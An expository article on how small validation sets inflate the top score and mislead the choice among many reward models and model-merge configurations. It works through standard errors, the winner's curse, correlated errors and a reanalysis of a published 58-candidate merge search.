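# How small validation sets mislead when selecting reward models and merge configurations

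## Reward models, model merging and how candidates are chosen

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, ideally a higher number for a response that people would like better. Developers of large language models use reward models to train chatbots and to choose among a chatbot's drafts. Teams usually train or merge many versions of a reward model, score each on a validation set (examples held back from training, often only a few hundred), and keep the one with the highest score. That score tends to overstate the chosen version's quality, and with so few examples, another version may be better.

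### What a reward model does

To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. They train it on preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt and two responses, with one response labelled as better.

Training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability that response $A$ beats response $B$:

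$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted probability that one response is better than the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training makes the labels in the data as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the response labelled better and $y^-$ is the other. Adding 5 to every score would not change this loss, so the raw scores of two reward models are not on a common scale, and teams compare accuracies instead.

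A finished reward model has two main jobs. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot under training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) nudges the chatbot's parameters towards responses that score higher. In best-of-$N$ sampling nobody retrains the chatbot at all: it writes $N$ responses to the same prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score,

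$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \le N} r(x, y_j).$$

Developers also use the same method offline to filter a large set of responses down to good training data. All these uses select for high scores, so they also select for responses that the reward model overrates.

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response labelled as better. Each pair counts as 0 or 1, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10, and guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether the reward model can find one correct response among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. An accuracy of 70% there is a much better result than 70% on pairs.

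The team wants a reward model that produces a good chatbot, but testing for that directly takes far more compute than measuring accuracy. Malik and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, needed about 8 minutes to run their benchmark on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Each of their PPO runs took 2 days on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), or 768 GPU-hours, enough for well over 5,000 runs of the benchmark.

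### Merging

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one model without any further training. The simplest method is weighted averaging, number by number:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the full lists of parameters of two models with the same architecture, and $\lambda$ is the weight.

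Averaging the weights of two models works when both were fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) from the same pre-trained model, because fine-tuning moves each only a short way from that starting point. Neural networks are highly non-linear, so the average of two unrelated networks usually performs badly. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that merging two fine-tuned reward models with weight $\lambda$ gave an accuracy at least as high as the same weighted average of the parents' accuracies, a property called linear mode connectivity. For models without a shared starting point, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points to methods that line up the two networks' hidden units before merging.

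Under linear mode connectivity, a merged model should score at least the weighted average of its parents' scores, but it may still score below the better parent. If the parents score 70% and 76%, an even merge should reach at least 73%, which is still below 76%. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a case, in which a reward model for generated images was merged with its base model at a range of weights. The merged models' accuracy lay above the straight line between the two originals, as expected, but the unmerged reward model was the most accurate.

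Other merges produce large gains. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) merged a general reward model with language models specialised in mathematics or code, averaging the inner layers and keeping the reward model's scoring layer. With a weight of 0.35 on one mathematics model, accuracy on the mathematics part of the benchmark RewardBench rose from 68.2% to 85.2%, with no new mathematics preference pairs for training. Accuracy on hard chat questions fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. Whether a merge helps therefore depends on the parent models, the weight and the task, and can only be found out by scoring the merged model.

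A more flexible family of methods works with task vectors. A task vector is what fine-tuning changed: the fine-tuned parameters minus the pre-trained ones, $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. The merge adds scaled task vectors back onto the ancestor:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda_A \tau_A + \lambda_B \tau_B$$

If the two weights sum to 1, the pre-trained parameters cancel and this is weighted averaging again. But the weights don't have to sum to 1, so a team can also add both changes at full strength.

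Two task vectors can also change the same parameter in opposite directions. Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, try to reduce this interference by keeping only a fraction $d$ of each task vector's entries, called the density, and setting the rest to zero. TIES keeps the entries with the largest magnitudes, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude for each parameter, and averages only the values with that sign. DARE chooses which entries to keep at random and multiplies them by $1/d$ to compensate for those it drops. The method, weights and density together make up the merge configuration.

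Model merging is now common practice. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged models from runs with different data or training settings at several stages, including reward modeling. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among the sources of reward in training. *AUTOMERGE* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated merge search, counts more than 38,000 merged language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

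### Why evaluation becomes the main cost

Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model using 64 GPU-hours for each pass through the data, 480 times as much compute as 8 minutes of evaluation. Merging requires only some arithmetic on existing files, with no training, so scoring takes nearly all the compute needed for each additional candidate.

Lu and colleagues' search for a good way to merge two general language models of 7 billion parameters took 31.18 hours, the longest of their searches. They attribute this mainly to model size and slow inference during evaluation. The search had 200 steps, so each took roughly nine minutes on average.

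The cost of evaluation is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of validation pairs, so a team that halves its validation set can try twice as many candidates for the same money. This is a bad trade because testing more candidates and using fewer pairs both make the top score less trustworthy.

### Where the labels come from

Each pair of responses needs a label marking which one is better. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and Lin and colleagues point out that specialised subjects require experts. Many teams therefore use another language model, called the judge, to label the pairs.

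The judge may compare the two responses directly. For *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues prompted PaLM-L, a large Google language model, to reason step by step about two summaries and choose the better one. One of the training mixtures that Malik and colleagues used contains 270,000 pairs that OpenAI's GPT-4o compared.

Alternatively, the judge scores each response alone, and a program builds the pairs afterwards. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how RLAIF-V, a dataset of responses to questions about images, was built this way. Its makers split every response into separate claims, had an open vision-language model assign a confidence to each claim, and combined the confidences into a score for the whole response. They then paired responses to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring one as better.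 They discarded pairs with very different lengths so that length would not determine the label.

Some teams add a second judge. For the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, GPT-4o first sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate. Claude then picked the most accurate of four responses, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

A set of pairs with labels from a model is a machine-labelled set. Accuracy on it is, strictly, agreement with the judge.

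The validation sets that teams use for everyday selection are often far smaller than the largest test sets. Ramé and colleagues tested on 92,000 comparisons labelled by machine, which is cheap. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 preference pairs with human labels and added 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses whose correctness a program can verify. Everyday sets are smaller partly because evaluation costs money and partly because every pair used for validation is unavailable for training. The pairs should also resemble the intended use, which is especially difficult for merging because it appeals most where suitable preference data are scarce. Lin and colleagues aimed to avoid collecting such data, but they still used a small validation set from the target subject to set their merge weight.

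Even a large benchmark has far fewer relevant prompts when a team cares about only one part of it. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, but only 183 on mathematics and 160 on following precise instructions.

### The selection loop

"Candidate" here means any reward model being compared, whether it is the result of a separate training run, a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through a run) or a merge.

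1. Produce $K$ candidates.
2. Score each on the same $n$ validation pairs. Candidate $k$'s selection score $s_k$ is the share of pairs it gets right.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest selection score; call it $\hat{k}$.
4. Report $s_{\hat{k}}$ as that candidate's accuracy.

The problem becomes visible in step 4. This step also seems the most harmless, because the number is already in the results table and a new measurement would require extra pairs.

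$K$ grows quickly because training choices multiply. Malik and colleagues tried three learning rates and one, two or three passes through the data, which makes nine runs for each base model and data mixture. With five base models of about 8 billion parameters and three data mixtures, the full grid would hold $9 \times 5 \times 3 = 135$ reward models with one random seed each. They skipped some cells, repeated others and ended up with around 120. One of their results tables lists the highest-scoring model for each base model and mixture across settings and seeds. Each entry is therefore the maximum of several noisy scores, although this is a natural way to present results in a survey of what training choices can achieve.

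Other sources of variety require even less thought. The runs in *WARM* differ in the order of the training data, the learning rate, the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off) and the checkpoint the reward model starts from.

Merging adds more candidates. Lin and colleagues varied the merge weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 settings for one pair of parents. Lu and colleagues used 11 settings for each of two methods without a density parameter and 36 for each of three methods with one, for a total of 130 configurations, again for one pair of parents. Li and colleagues used 400 machine-labelled pairs to choose among 58 merged candidates for each text reward model. DARE drops entries at random, so the same configuration with a new seed is a new candidate.

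Suppose a team trains 18 reward models, one for each combination of three seeds, three learning rates and two data mixtures. This is an ordinary week's work for a well-equipped group. The 18 models form 153 pairs, and merging each pair at nine intermediate weights gives 1,377 candidates without any further training. The supply of merges is practically unlimited, but most teams would score only a fraction of them. Merges at neighbouring weights are also near-copies of each other, so 1,377 candidates provide fewer than 1,377 independent chances to score well by luck.

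Some methods don't use a grid search. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a reward model with several parallel sub-networks that are merged into one after training, and fits most of the merging weights directly to a calibration set of preferences. Evolutionary searches generate new configurations from the best earlier ones. Both approaches use the validation or calibration pairs to create candidates as well as to judge them.

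### A wrong report and a wrong choice

The selection loop can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can report an inaccurate score, or it can select a candidate when a better one was available.

Let $a_k$ be the true accuracy of candidate $k$: its accuracy on unlimited new pairs from the intended distribution with correct labels. Let $b_k$ be its accuracy on unlimited new pairs with labels from the same judge as the validation set. The error in the report then splits into two parts:

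$$s_{\hat{k}} - a_{\hat{k}} = \underbrace{(s_{\hat{k}} - b_{\hat{k}})}_{\text{inflation}} + \underbrace{(b_{\hat{k}} - a_{\hat{k}})}_{\text{label error}}$$

The accuracy that the team gave up by not picking the best candidate is a separate quantity, $\max_k a_k - a_{\hat{k}}$.

The reported score can be far off even when the choice of candidate loses little accuracy, and the reverse can also happen. If twenty candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and the labels are correct, the highest of their noisy scores will almost certainly exceed 70%. The reported score is then too high, but the choice loses no accuracy because the candidates are equally good. If two candidates have true accuracies of 74% and 71% but score 71% and 72% by chance, the team keeps the worse one and reports 72%. That report is only one point too high, but the chosen candidate is three points less accurate than the one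 rejected.

Errors in the reported score and errors in the ranking also need different remedies. An audit set of fresh pairs that played no part in selection can correct the reported score, but by then any better candidate has already been discarded. A judge that overrates every candidate by the same five points makes the reported score wrong without changing the ranking, while one that overrates some candidates more than others can distort both.

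Ramé and colleagues ranked individual reward models by accuracy on their 92,000 comparisons, then used the top two for best-of-$N$ sampling, with up to 1,000 summaries per prompt from T5, an older Google language model. The second-ranked model picked better summaries than the first. With a set that large, too few pairs is probably not the reason, unless the two models were nearly tied. The summaries in the comparisons came from a different family of models, so accuracy on them may not have measured how well a reward model judges T5's summaries. A third, larger reward model decided which summaries were better, and it agreed with the labels on only 80.1% of the comparisons, so this single case is only suggestive.

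## Why the best score among many candidates is too high

Suppose a team fixes its list of candidates in advance, scores each one on the same fair sample of pairs, and looks at the results only at the end. Each score is then unbiased, meaning that its average over all the validation sets the team might have drawn is $b_k$, candidate $k$'s accuracy on unlimited new pairs labeled by the same judge. The highest score is still too high on average, because most winners come top partly by being good and partly by being lucky with the sample. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the same problem affects decisions in general. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased.

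### The noise in one score

A candidate gets each pair right (1) or wrong (0). If its accuracy is $p$, one such result has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent results has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the accuracy it estimates:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy, $e$ is 4.3 percentage points with 100 pairs, 2.2 with 400 and 1.1 with 1,600, so halving the noise takes four times as many pairs. With 400 pairs, about one score in twenty differs from the true accuracy by more than 4.2 points. The accuracy affects $e$ less than the number of pairs does. With 400 pairs, $e$ is 2.4 points at 60% accuracy and 1.5 at 90%.

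The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If a team builds four pairs from each prompt, a candidate will tend to get them right or wrong together, so its score on 400 pairs from 100 prompts will be noisier than the formula implies. In the worst case, the score will be as noisy as one from 100 independent pairs.

### The highest of many noisy scores

Now take $K$ candidates with the same accuracy and independent errors. With a few hundred pairs the scores are close to normally distributed, so candidate $k$ scores $p + eZ_k$, where $Z_k$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The team keeps the largest, and the expected inflation is

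$$e\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k \le K} Z_k\Big].$$

For two candidates the expected maximum $\kappa_K$ is easy to work out. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The average is zero in expectation and the expected gap is $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$, so $\kappa_2 \approx 0.56$. For longer lists, the maximum stays below $z$ only if all $K$ draws do, which has probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and hence its mean:

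$$\kappa_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, K\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz$$

A computer can evaluate this instantly. The usual shortcut, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, is much too large when there are few candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03. Even for 100 candidates, it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51.

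Expected inflation, in points, for equally good candidates with 75% accuracy and independent errors:

| Candidates $K$ | $\kappa_K$ | $n=100$ | $n=400$ | $n=1{,}600$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

With 100 candidates and 100 pairs, the team would report about 86% for a reward model that is exactly as good as the 99 it threw away. (The normal curve exaggerates slightly here. A score of 75% has less room above it than below, so the real upper tail is thinner, which takes roughly half a point off this entry and a tenth of a point off the one for 400 pairs.)

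Most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates. With 400 pairs, the first ten inflate the best score by 3.3 points, and the next ninety add only 2.1. A team that has tried just a few settings can therefore overestimate its best score by more than it may expect.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates, so comparing methods by their best scores favors the method with more candidates. Suppose a team compares the best of 130 merges with the best of nine training runs. If all 139 reward models are equally good and their errors are independent, the best merge will still score about 2.4 points higher on average on 400 validation pairs.

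Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured this kind of distortion with kernel classifiers, which are small models. On thirteen datasets, they compared tuning the settings once on all the data before splitting it into training and test parts with tuning them separately within each split, using only the training part. The first method made the classifier's error look lower on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, although there were only two settings to tune. These differences are small compared with those in the table above, but on many of the datasets they were as large as the differences between competing learning algorithms. A second common shortcut biased the results significantly more in favor of one classifier than another on five of the thirteen datasets, so a comparison can be wrong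 even when everyone uses the same flawed method.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. If several bidders estimate the value of the same oil lease and the highest estimate wins, the winner has probably overestimated. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats auctions and model selection as two cases of the same rule and also considers bidders whose estimates differ in precision. Among ten bidders with unbiased estimates, one who knows the exact value wins only if the other nine all estimate too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, if a team scores one reward model on 5,000 pairs and nine equally good ones on 100 pairs each, the model scored on 5,000 pairs will almost never get the highest score.

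This problem has been known for decades, but people keep forgetting it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, credit the idea to Harrison and March in 1984 and to Smith and Winkler. They reviewed 55 papers that reported the benefits of data-driven decision rules in *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler's article, and found that all but two used a method subject to the winner's curse. In a simulated refugee-placement problem where no rule could beat random placement, that method reported employment gains of around 60%. Part of this error came from systematic errors in the predictions, which fresh data does not remove.

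### When the candidates really differ

Real candidates are not equally good. Let $s$, without a subscript, be the standard deviation of their accuracies $b_k$. A candidate's score differs from the average score partly because its accuracy differs from the average accuracy (variance $s^2$) and partly because of noise (variance $e^2$). The reliability of the scores is the real share of that variance:

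$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Reliability also gives the best guess about any one candidate. If accuracies and errors are both normal, the expected real lead of a candidate, given its lead in the scores, is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores, times the lead in the scores. The noise has nothing to do with the accuracy, so the covariance is just $s^2$, and the ratio is $h^2$. The winner's lead over the average therefore splits as follows:

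$$\underbrace{\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}_{\text{lead in the scores}} \;=\; \underbrace{h^2\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}_{\text{real lead}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-h^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}_{\text{inflation}}$$

If a team scores 100 candidates on 400 pairs, and the candidates' true accuracies average 75% with a spread of $s = 1$ point, then $e^2 = 4.69$ and the reliability is $1/5.69$, or about 0.18. The winner scores 5.98 points above the average, of which 1.05 points are real and 4.93 are luck. The team therefore reports an accuracy of about 81% for a reward model whose true accuracy is about 76%.

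The most accurate of the 100 candidates is on average 2.51 points above the mean, so picking the top scorer also gives up about 1.5 points. With 1,600 pairs, the reliability rises to 0.46, the top scorer's real lead over the mean rises to 1.7 points, and the inflation in its score falls to 2.0 points.

Arbuzov writes the inflation more compactly as $e\sqrt{1-h^2}\,\kappa_K$, where $h^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. With no real differences, $h^2$ is zero and the earlier table applies. Real differences reduce the inflation slowly. When they account for half the variance, 71% of the tabulated value remains.

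A team can get a rough idea of $s$ by subtracting $e^2$ from the observed variance of the scores, if the errors are independent. If the scores of 100 candidates on 400 pairs have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, noise alone would produce about that much spread, and the ranking carries almost no information.

Smith and Winkler worked out the case of three options with evenly spaced true values. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error that had made the expected disappointment too small. When neighbouring options are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 in the original article. For reward models at 75% accuracy on 400 pairs, one standard error is 2.2 points. If three candidates are spaced that far apart, the chosen one's score is too high by 1.2 points on average, and the team picks the best candidate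 73% of the time. The team picks the best one only half the time if the spacing is 0.9 points, and more than 90% of the time only if the spacing is above about 4.3 points.

Noise in validation scores makes the chosen settings vary, as well as raising the winning score. Cawley and Talbot trained classifiers on one fixed set of 256 examples, drawn from an artificial problem so that they could compute the true error exactly. They used validation to choose values for two settings, and repeated this with 100 different validation sets. With 64 validation examples, the chosen values ranged from some that made the classifier far too crude to others that made it memorise its training data. With 256, the values clustered around the best ones, and far fewer choices were bad.

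They also make a more general point: the expected squared error of any score is its squared bias plus its variance. Because a bias common to all candidates doesn't change their ranking, a slightly biased score with little noise can be better for choosing a candidate than an unbiased score with a lot of noise.

### Candidates that make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that the candidates' sampling errors are independent, which is unrealistic for reward models. The same pairs will be easy or hard for candidates that share a base model and most of their training data. If the validation set happens to contain many easy pairs, all their scores rise together, which gives no candidate an advantage over the others.

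Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two candidates' errors, assumed equal for every two candidates on the list. Each error then splits into a shared part with variance $\rho e^2$ and an individual part with variance $(1-\rho)e^2$. Only the individual part affects the ranking, so the noise that matters for selection is

$$e_\eta = e\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

For equally good candidates, expected inflation falls to $e\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\kappa_K$, which is 29% below the tabulated values at $\rho = 0.5$ and 68% below them at $\rho = 0.9$.

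Discordant pairs, the ones that one candidate gets right and the other wrong, are what separates two candidates. Pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel when the team compares their scores. If both have accuracy $p$ and a share $q$ of the pairs is discordant, then $q = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$, and so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{q}{2p(1-p)}.$$

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The models' mean accuracy was 75.6%. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors were independent. One was right and the other wrong on the remaining 15%, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.6. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%, so about a third of this large test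 set didn't help rank them.

Raw agreement can mislead because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. Mania and colleagues also looked at 20 models from an automated search on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found 97.5% agreement. These models were 96.8% accurate, and at that accuracy even independent errors would produce 94% agreement. The formula again gives $\rho \approx 0.6$, even though raw agreement is far higher than on ImageNet.

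If reward models behave similarly, inflation is smaller in the example with 100 candidates and 400 pairs. With $s = 1$ point and $\rho = 0.6$, the winner's score leads by 4.3 points, of which 1.5 are real and 2.8 are inflation. With independent errors, 1.05 points were real and 4.93 were inflation. The errors of merges at neighbouring weights presumably overlap much more than those of 66 different image classifiers, but the real differences between the merges are also smaller. Two candidates that disagree on only 2% of pairs cannot differ by more than 2 points in accuracy. Adding near-copies to a list therefore adds little inflation, but also little chance of finding a much better candidate.

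*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) helps show how pessimistic the independent case is. It analysed 14,400 runs in which a random search tried 500 settings of a classifier. For the smallest datasets (500 examples, 100 of them for validation), the paper's regression gives a final gap between validation and test accuracy of 3.0 points for the simplest classifier and 5.1 for CatBoost, a more flexible method. Five hundred equally good candidates with independent errors would have produced a gap of about 9 points at 90% accuracy and 13 at 75%. The observed gap is smaller partly because the candidates' errors overlap and some settings really are better than others. Schneider and colleagues also retrained each classifier on all the data before testing it, which raises test accuracy a little. The table above is best read as the worst case for a fixed list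 of candidates.

The size of the validation set matters more than the overlap between models. Mania and colleagues calculate that, without assuming any overlap, a team could score 257,397 models of typical accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score is within 1 point of its model's true accuracy. Overlap raises that number of models about fourfold. With 400 validation pairs, the score of a single candidate whose true accuracy is 75% is off by more than 1 point about 64% of the time.

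### Hu and Tang's Proposition 1

Hu and Tang combine shared error, individual error and real differences in one result. They study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions in rounds. In each round the system compares $K$ candidates with the current version, the incumbent. Let $\Delta_k$ be candidate $k$'s true gain over the incumbent and $\hat\Delta_k$ its measured gain. They assume

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k, \qquad \Delta_k \sim N(\mu, s^2), \quad c \sim N(0, e_c^2), \quad \eta_k \sim N(0, e_\eta^2),$$

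with all of these independent. The error $c$ has no subscript because every candidate faces the same incumbent and the same test items. If the incumbent happened to do badly on those items, every candidate looks better than it is.

The derivation starts by subtracting the average measured gain, $\bar m$, from each candidate's measured gain. Since $c$ is in all of them, it cancels. What remains varies with variance $\sigma_w^2 = s^2 + e_\eta^2$, and the real share of that is the within-group reliability $h_w^2 = s^2/\sigma_w^2$. The argument from the previous pages then applies unchanged. For the top scorer $\hat k$, with $\bar\Delta$ the average true gain,

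$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Delta_{\hat k} - \bar m] = \sigma_w \kappa_K, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\hat k} - \bar\Delta] = h_w^2\,\sigma_w \kappa_K.$$

Adding the shared error back gives the amount by which the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain:

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}}\;\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

$\mathbb{E}[c]$ is zero on fresh items, but it may not be zero if the same items helped choose the incumbent in an earlier round. A team without an incumbent can apply the same formula to the scores themselves, with $e_\eta^2 = (1-\rho)e^2$. Animal breeders have long used a version without shared error, the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

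The standard error reported with a score includes both kinds of error. A team that uses the full $e$ in the reliability formula will therefore underestimate how reliably the scores rank the candidates, because shared error doesn't affect the ranking. In the example with $\rho = 0.6$, the team would calculate a reliability of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.35.

To estimate $e_\eta^2$, a team needs to know which pairs each candidate got right, not just its total score. For any two candidates, the team takes the difference between their results on each pair ($-1$, 0 or 1) and divides the variance of these differences by $2n$. Averaging this value over all combinations of two candidates gives the estimate for the list. In Hu and Tang's runs, individual error made up 44 to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain. One would expect about half if the incumbent's mistakes overlap with the candidates'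 as much as the candidates' mistakes overlap with each other. Their experiments broadly support the formula, although it overstates reliability when a few candidates are extremely bad.

### Should a team search less?

Trying more candidates increases inflation, but it also yields a better reward model. In the example with 400 pairs, a spread of 1 point and independent errors, going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the winner's real lead over the average from 0.65 to 1.05 points, and inflation from 3.0 to 4.9 points. With 1,000 candidates, the real lead is 1.4 points and inflation is 6.4. A team that stops at 10 to limit inflation ends up with a less accurate reward model, when it could have tried more candidates and measured the winner again on fresh pairs.

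The trade-off changes when evaluation is the main cost. Suppose a team can afford 40,000 scorings, meaning one candidate judged on one pair, and can produce as many merges as it likes for free. It can split the budget in several ways (again with average accuracy 75%, $s = 1$ point and independent errors):

| Candidates | Pairs each | Lead in the scores | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
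| 10 | 4,000 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 1,600 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 800 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 400 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 100 | 13.2 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

The last row has by far the highest top score but the worst reward model. The best split is about 20 candidates, though anything from 10 to 50 is nearly as good. If errors are correlated at 0.6, the best number rises to between 30 and 40, because the overlap in errors makes each pair more informative about differences between candidates.

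In this model, with a fixed number of pairs, adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected accuracy, provided the new candidates are as good on average as the rest. Suppose a team has ten carefully trained reward models, all with 75% true accuracy, and adds 1,000 random merges, all with 72%. With 100 pairs, the best of the ten scores about 82% and the best merge about 86%, so the team will usually pick a merge and lose 3 points of accuracy. With 1,600 pairs, the best of the ten scores about 76.7% and the best merge about 75.6%, so the team will usually pick one of the ten.

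Cawley and Talbot found something similar with real data. They tuned the same classifier either with one scale for all the input features or with a separate scale for each. The second, more flexible method could produce every classifier the simple method could, so it should have done at least as well. On most of the thirteen datasets it did significantly worse. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible method reached a better selection score, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple method. The flexible method was significantly better only on the largest dataset, which had 1,300 training examples, where its error was 2.2% compared with 3.0%. When they tracked the flexible search on 1,000 small artificial samples, the true error fell on average for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, while the selection score kept improving.

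Such losses seem to happen, but not in most searches. Schneider and colleagues examined seven published collections of tuning runs, all from random searches or fixed grids. In about 61% of the runs, the search found at least a small real improvement. Among those runs, the final choice was as good on test data as any earlier front-runner in 60% of cases, and worse than the very first setting tried in about 10%. Longer searches made it more likely that the team had passed over a better earlier choice, but the effect levelled off, and larger datasets and repeated cross-validation both reduced it. A rule for stopping the search early helped only a little, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that one reason is that stopping too soon can miss settings that really are better.

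## A worked case: 58 merged reward models scored on 400 pairs

Li and colleagues published every validation score from their merge search, which lets readers compare them with what chance would produce. They reported no statistics on the scores, so the averages, spreads, expected values and probabilities below come from a reanalysis of their tables.

### The search

The goal was to build a reward model for answers to questions about images without collecting preferences about images. Each merge combined a text reward model, which has learned preferences but can't process images, with a vision-language model, which can process images but judges answers poorly. The text reward models were Tulu-2.5-RM and Tulu-3-RM, with 8 billion parameters each. Both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, as does the language part of the vision-language model, Llama-3.2-Vision. Each merge combined the inner layers of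 one reward model with those of the vision-language model, then added the vision-language model's image-processing parts and the reward model's scoring layer.

Five merging methods gave $11 + 11 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 58$ configurations for each text reward model. Two of the methods, weighted averaging and adding both task vectors at a common weight, each used 11 weights from 0 to 1. The other three, TIES, DARE with task vectors and DARE with TIES, each combined three weights (0.5, 0.7 and 1.0) with four densities (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), which makes 12 settings per method.

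The researchers scored each merged reward model on 400 pairs from RLAIF-V, labeled by an open vision-language model, and kept the best setting for each method. They used another 100 pairs to break ties. With Tulu-2.5-RM, three of the five methods had settings tied for best.

Scoring took little compute. Li and colleagues put it at about 1.5 hours per method on a consumer graphics card, or 7.5 hours for all 58 candidates. Merging took roughly 15 hours but ran on ordinary processors. At the same scoring rate, using 1,600 pairs instead of 400 would have added about 22 hours on one card.

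### How much of the spread is luck

These are the results with Tulu-2.5-RM. The last column is accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a separate benchmark, for the setting that scored highest on the 400 pairs.

| Method | Settings | Mean score (recalculated) | Standard deviation (recalculated) | Best score | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging | 11 | 49.4 | 2.3 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Task vectors | 11 | 53.3 | 2.0 | 55.3 | 57.9 |
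| TIES | 12 | 52.4 | 1.5 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| DARE + task vectors | 12 | 53.7 | 2.4 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| DARE + TIES | 12 | 53.4 | 2.1 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

The 58 candidates have a mean accuracy of 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.55 points. At that accuracy, a single score on 400 pairs has a standard error of 2.5 points. So the scores vary about as much as they would if every candidate were equally good and made its errors independently.

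The best score, 56.5%, is lower than expected from luck alone. If all 58 candidates were equally good and made independent errors, the top score would average 58.3%. Random guessing by all 58 would still give an average top score of 55.8%. Ten of the real candidates scored below 50%, the expected score for guessing. The search with Tulu-3-RM gave similar results, with a mean of 52.4% and a standard deviation of 2.44 points. Its best score was 58.0%, close to the 58.1% expected from luck alone.

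All 58 candidates were scored on the same 400 pairs, so their errors probably overlap. If they do, luck accounts for less than 2.5 points of spread, and some of the observed 2.55 points must come from real differences in quality between the candidates.

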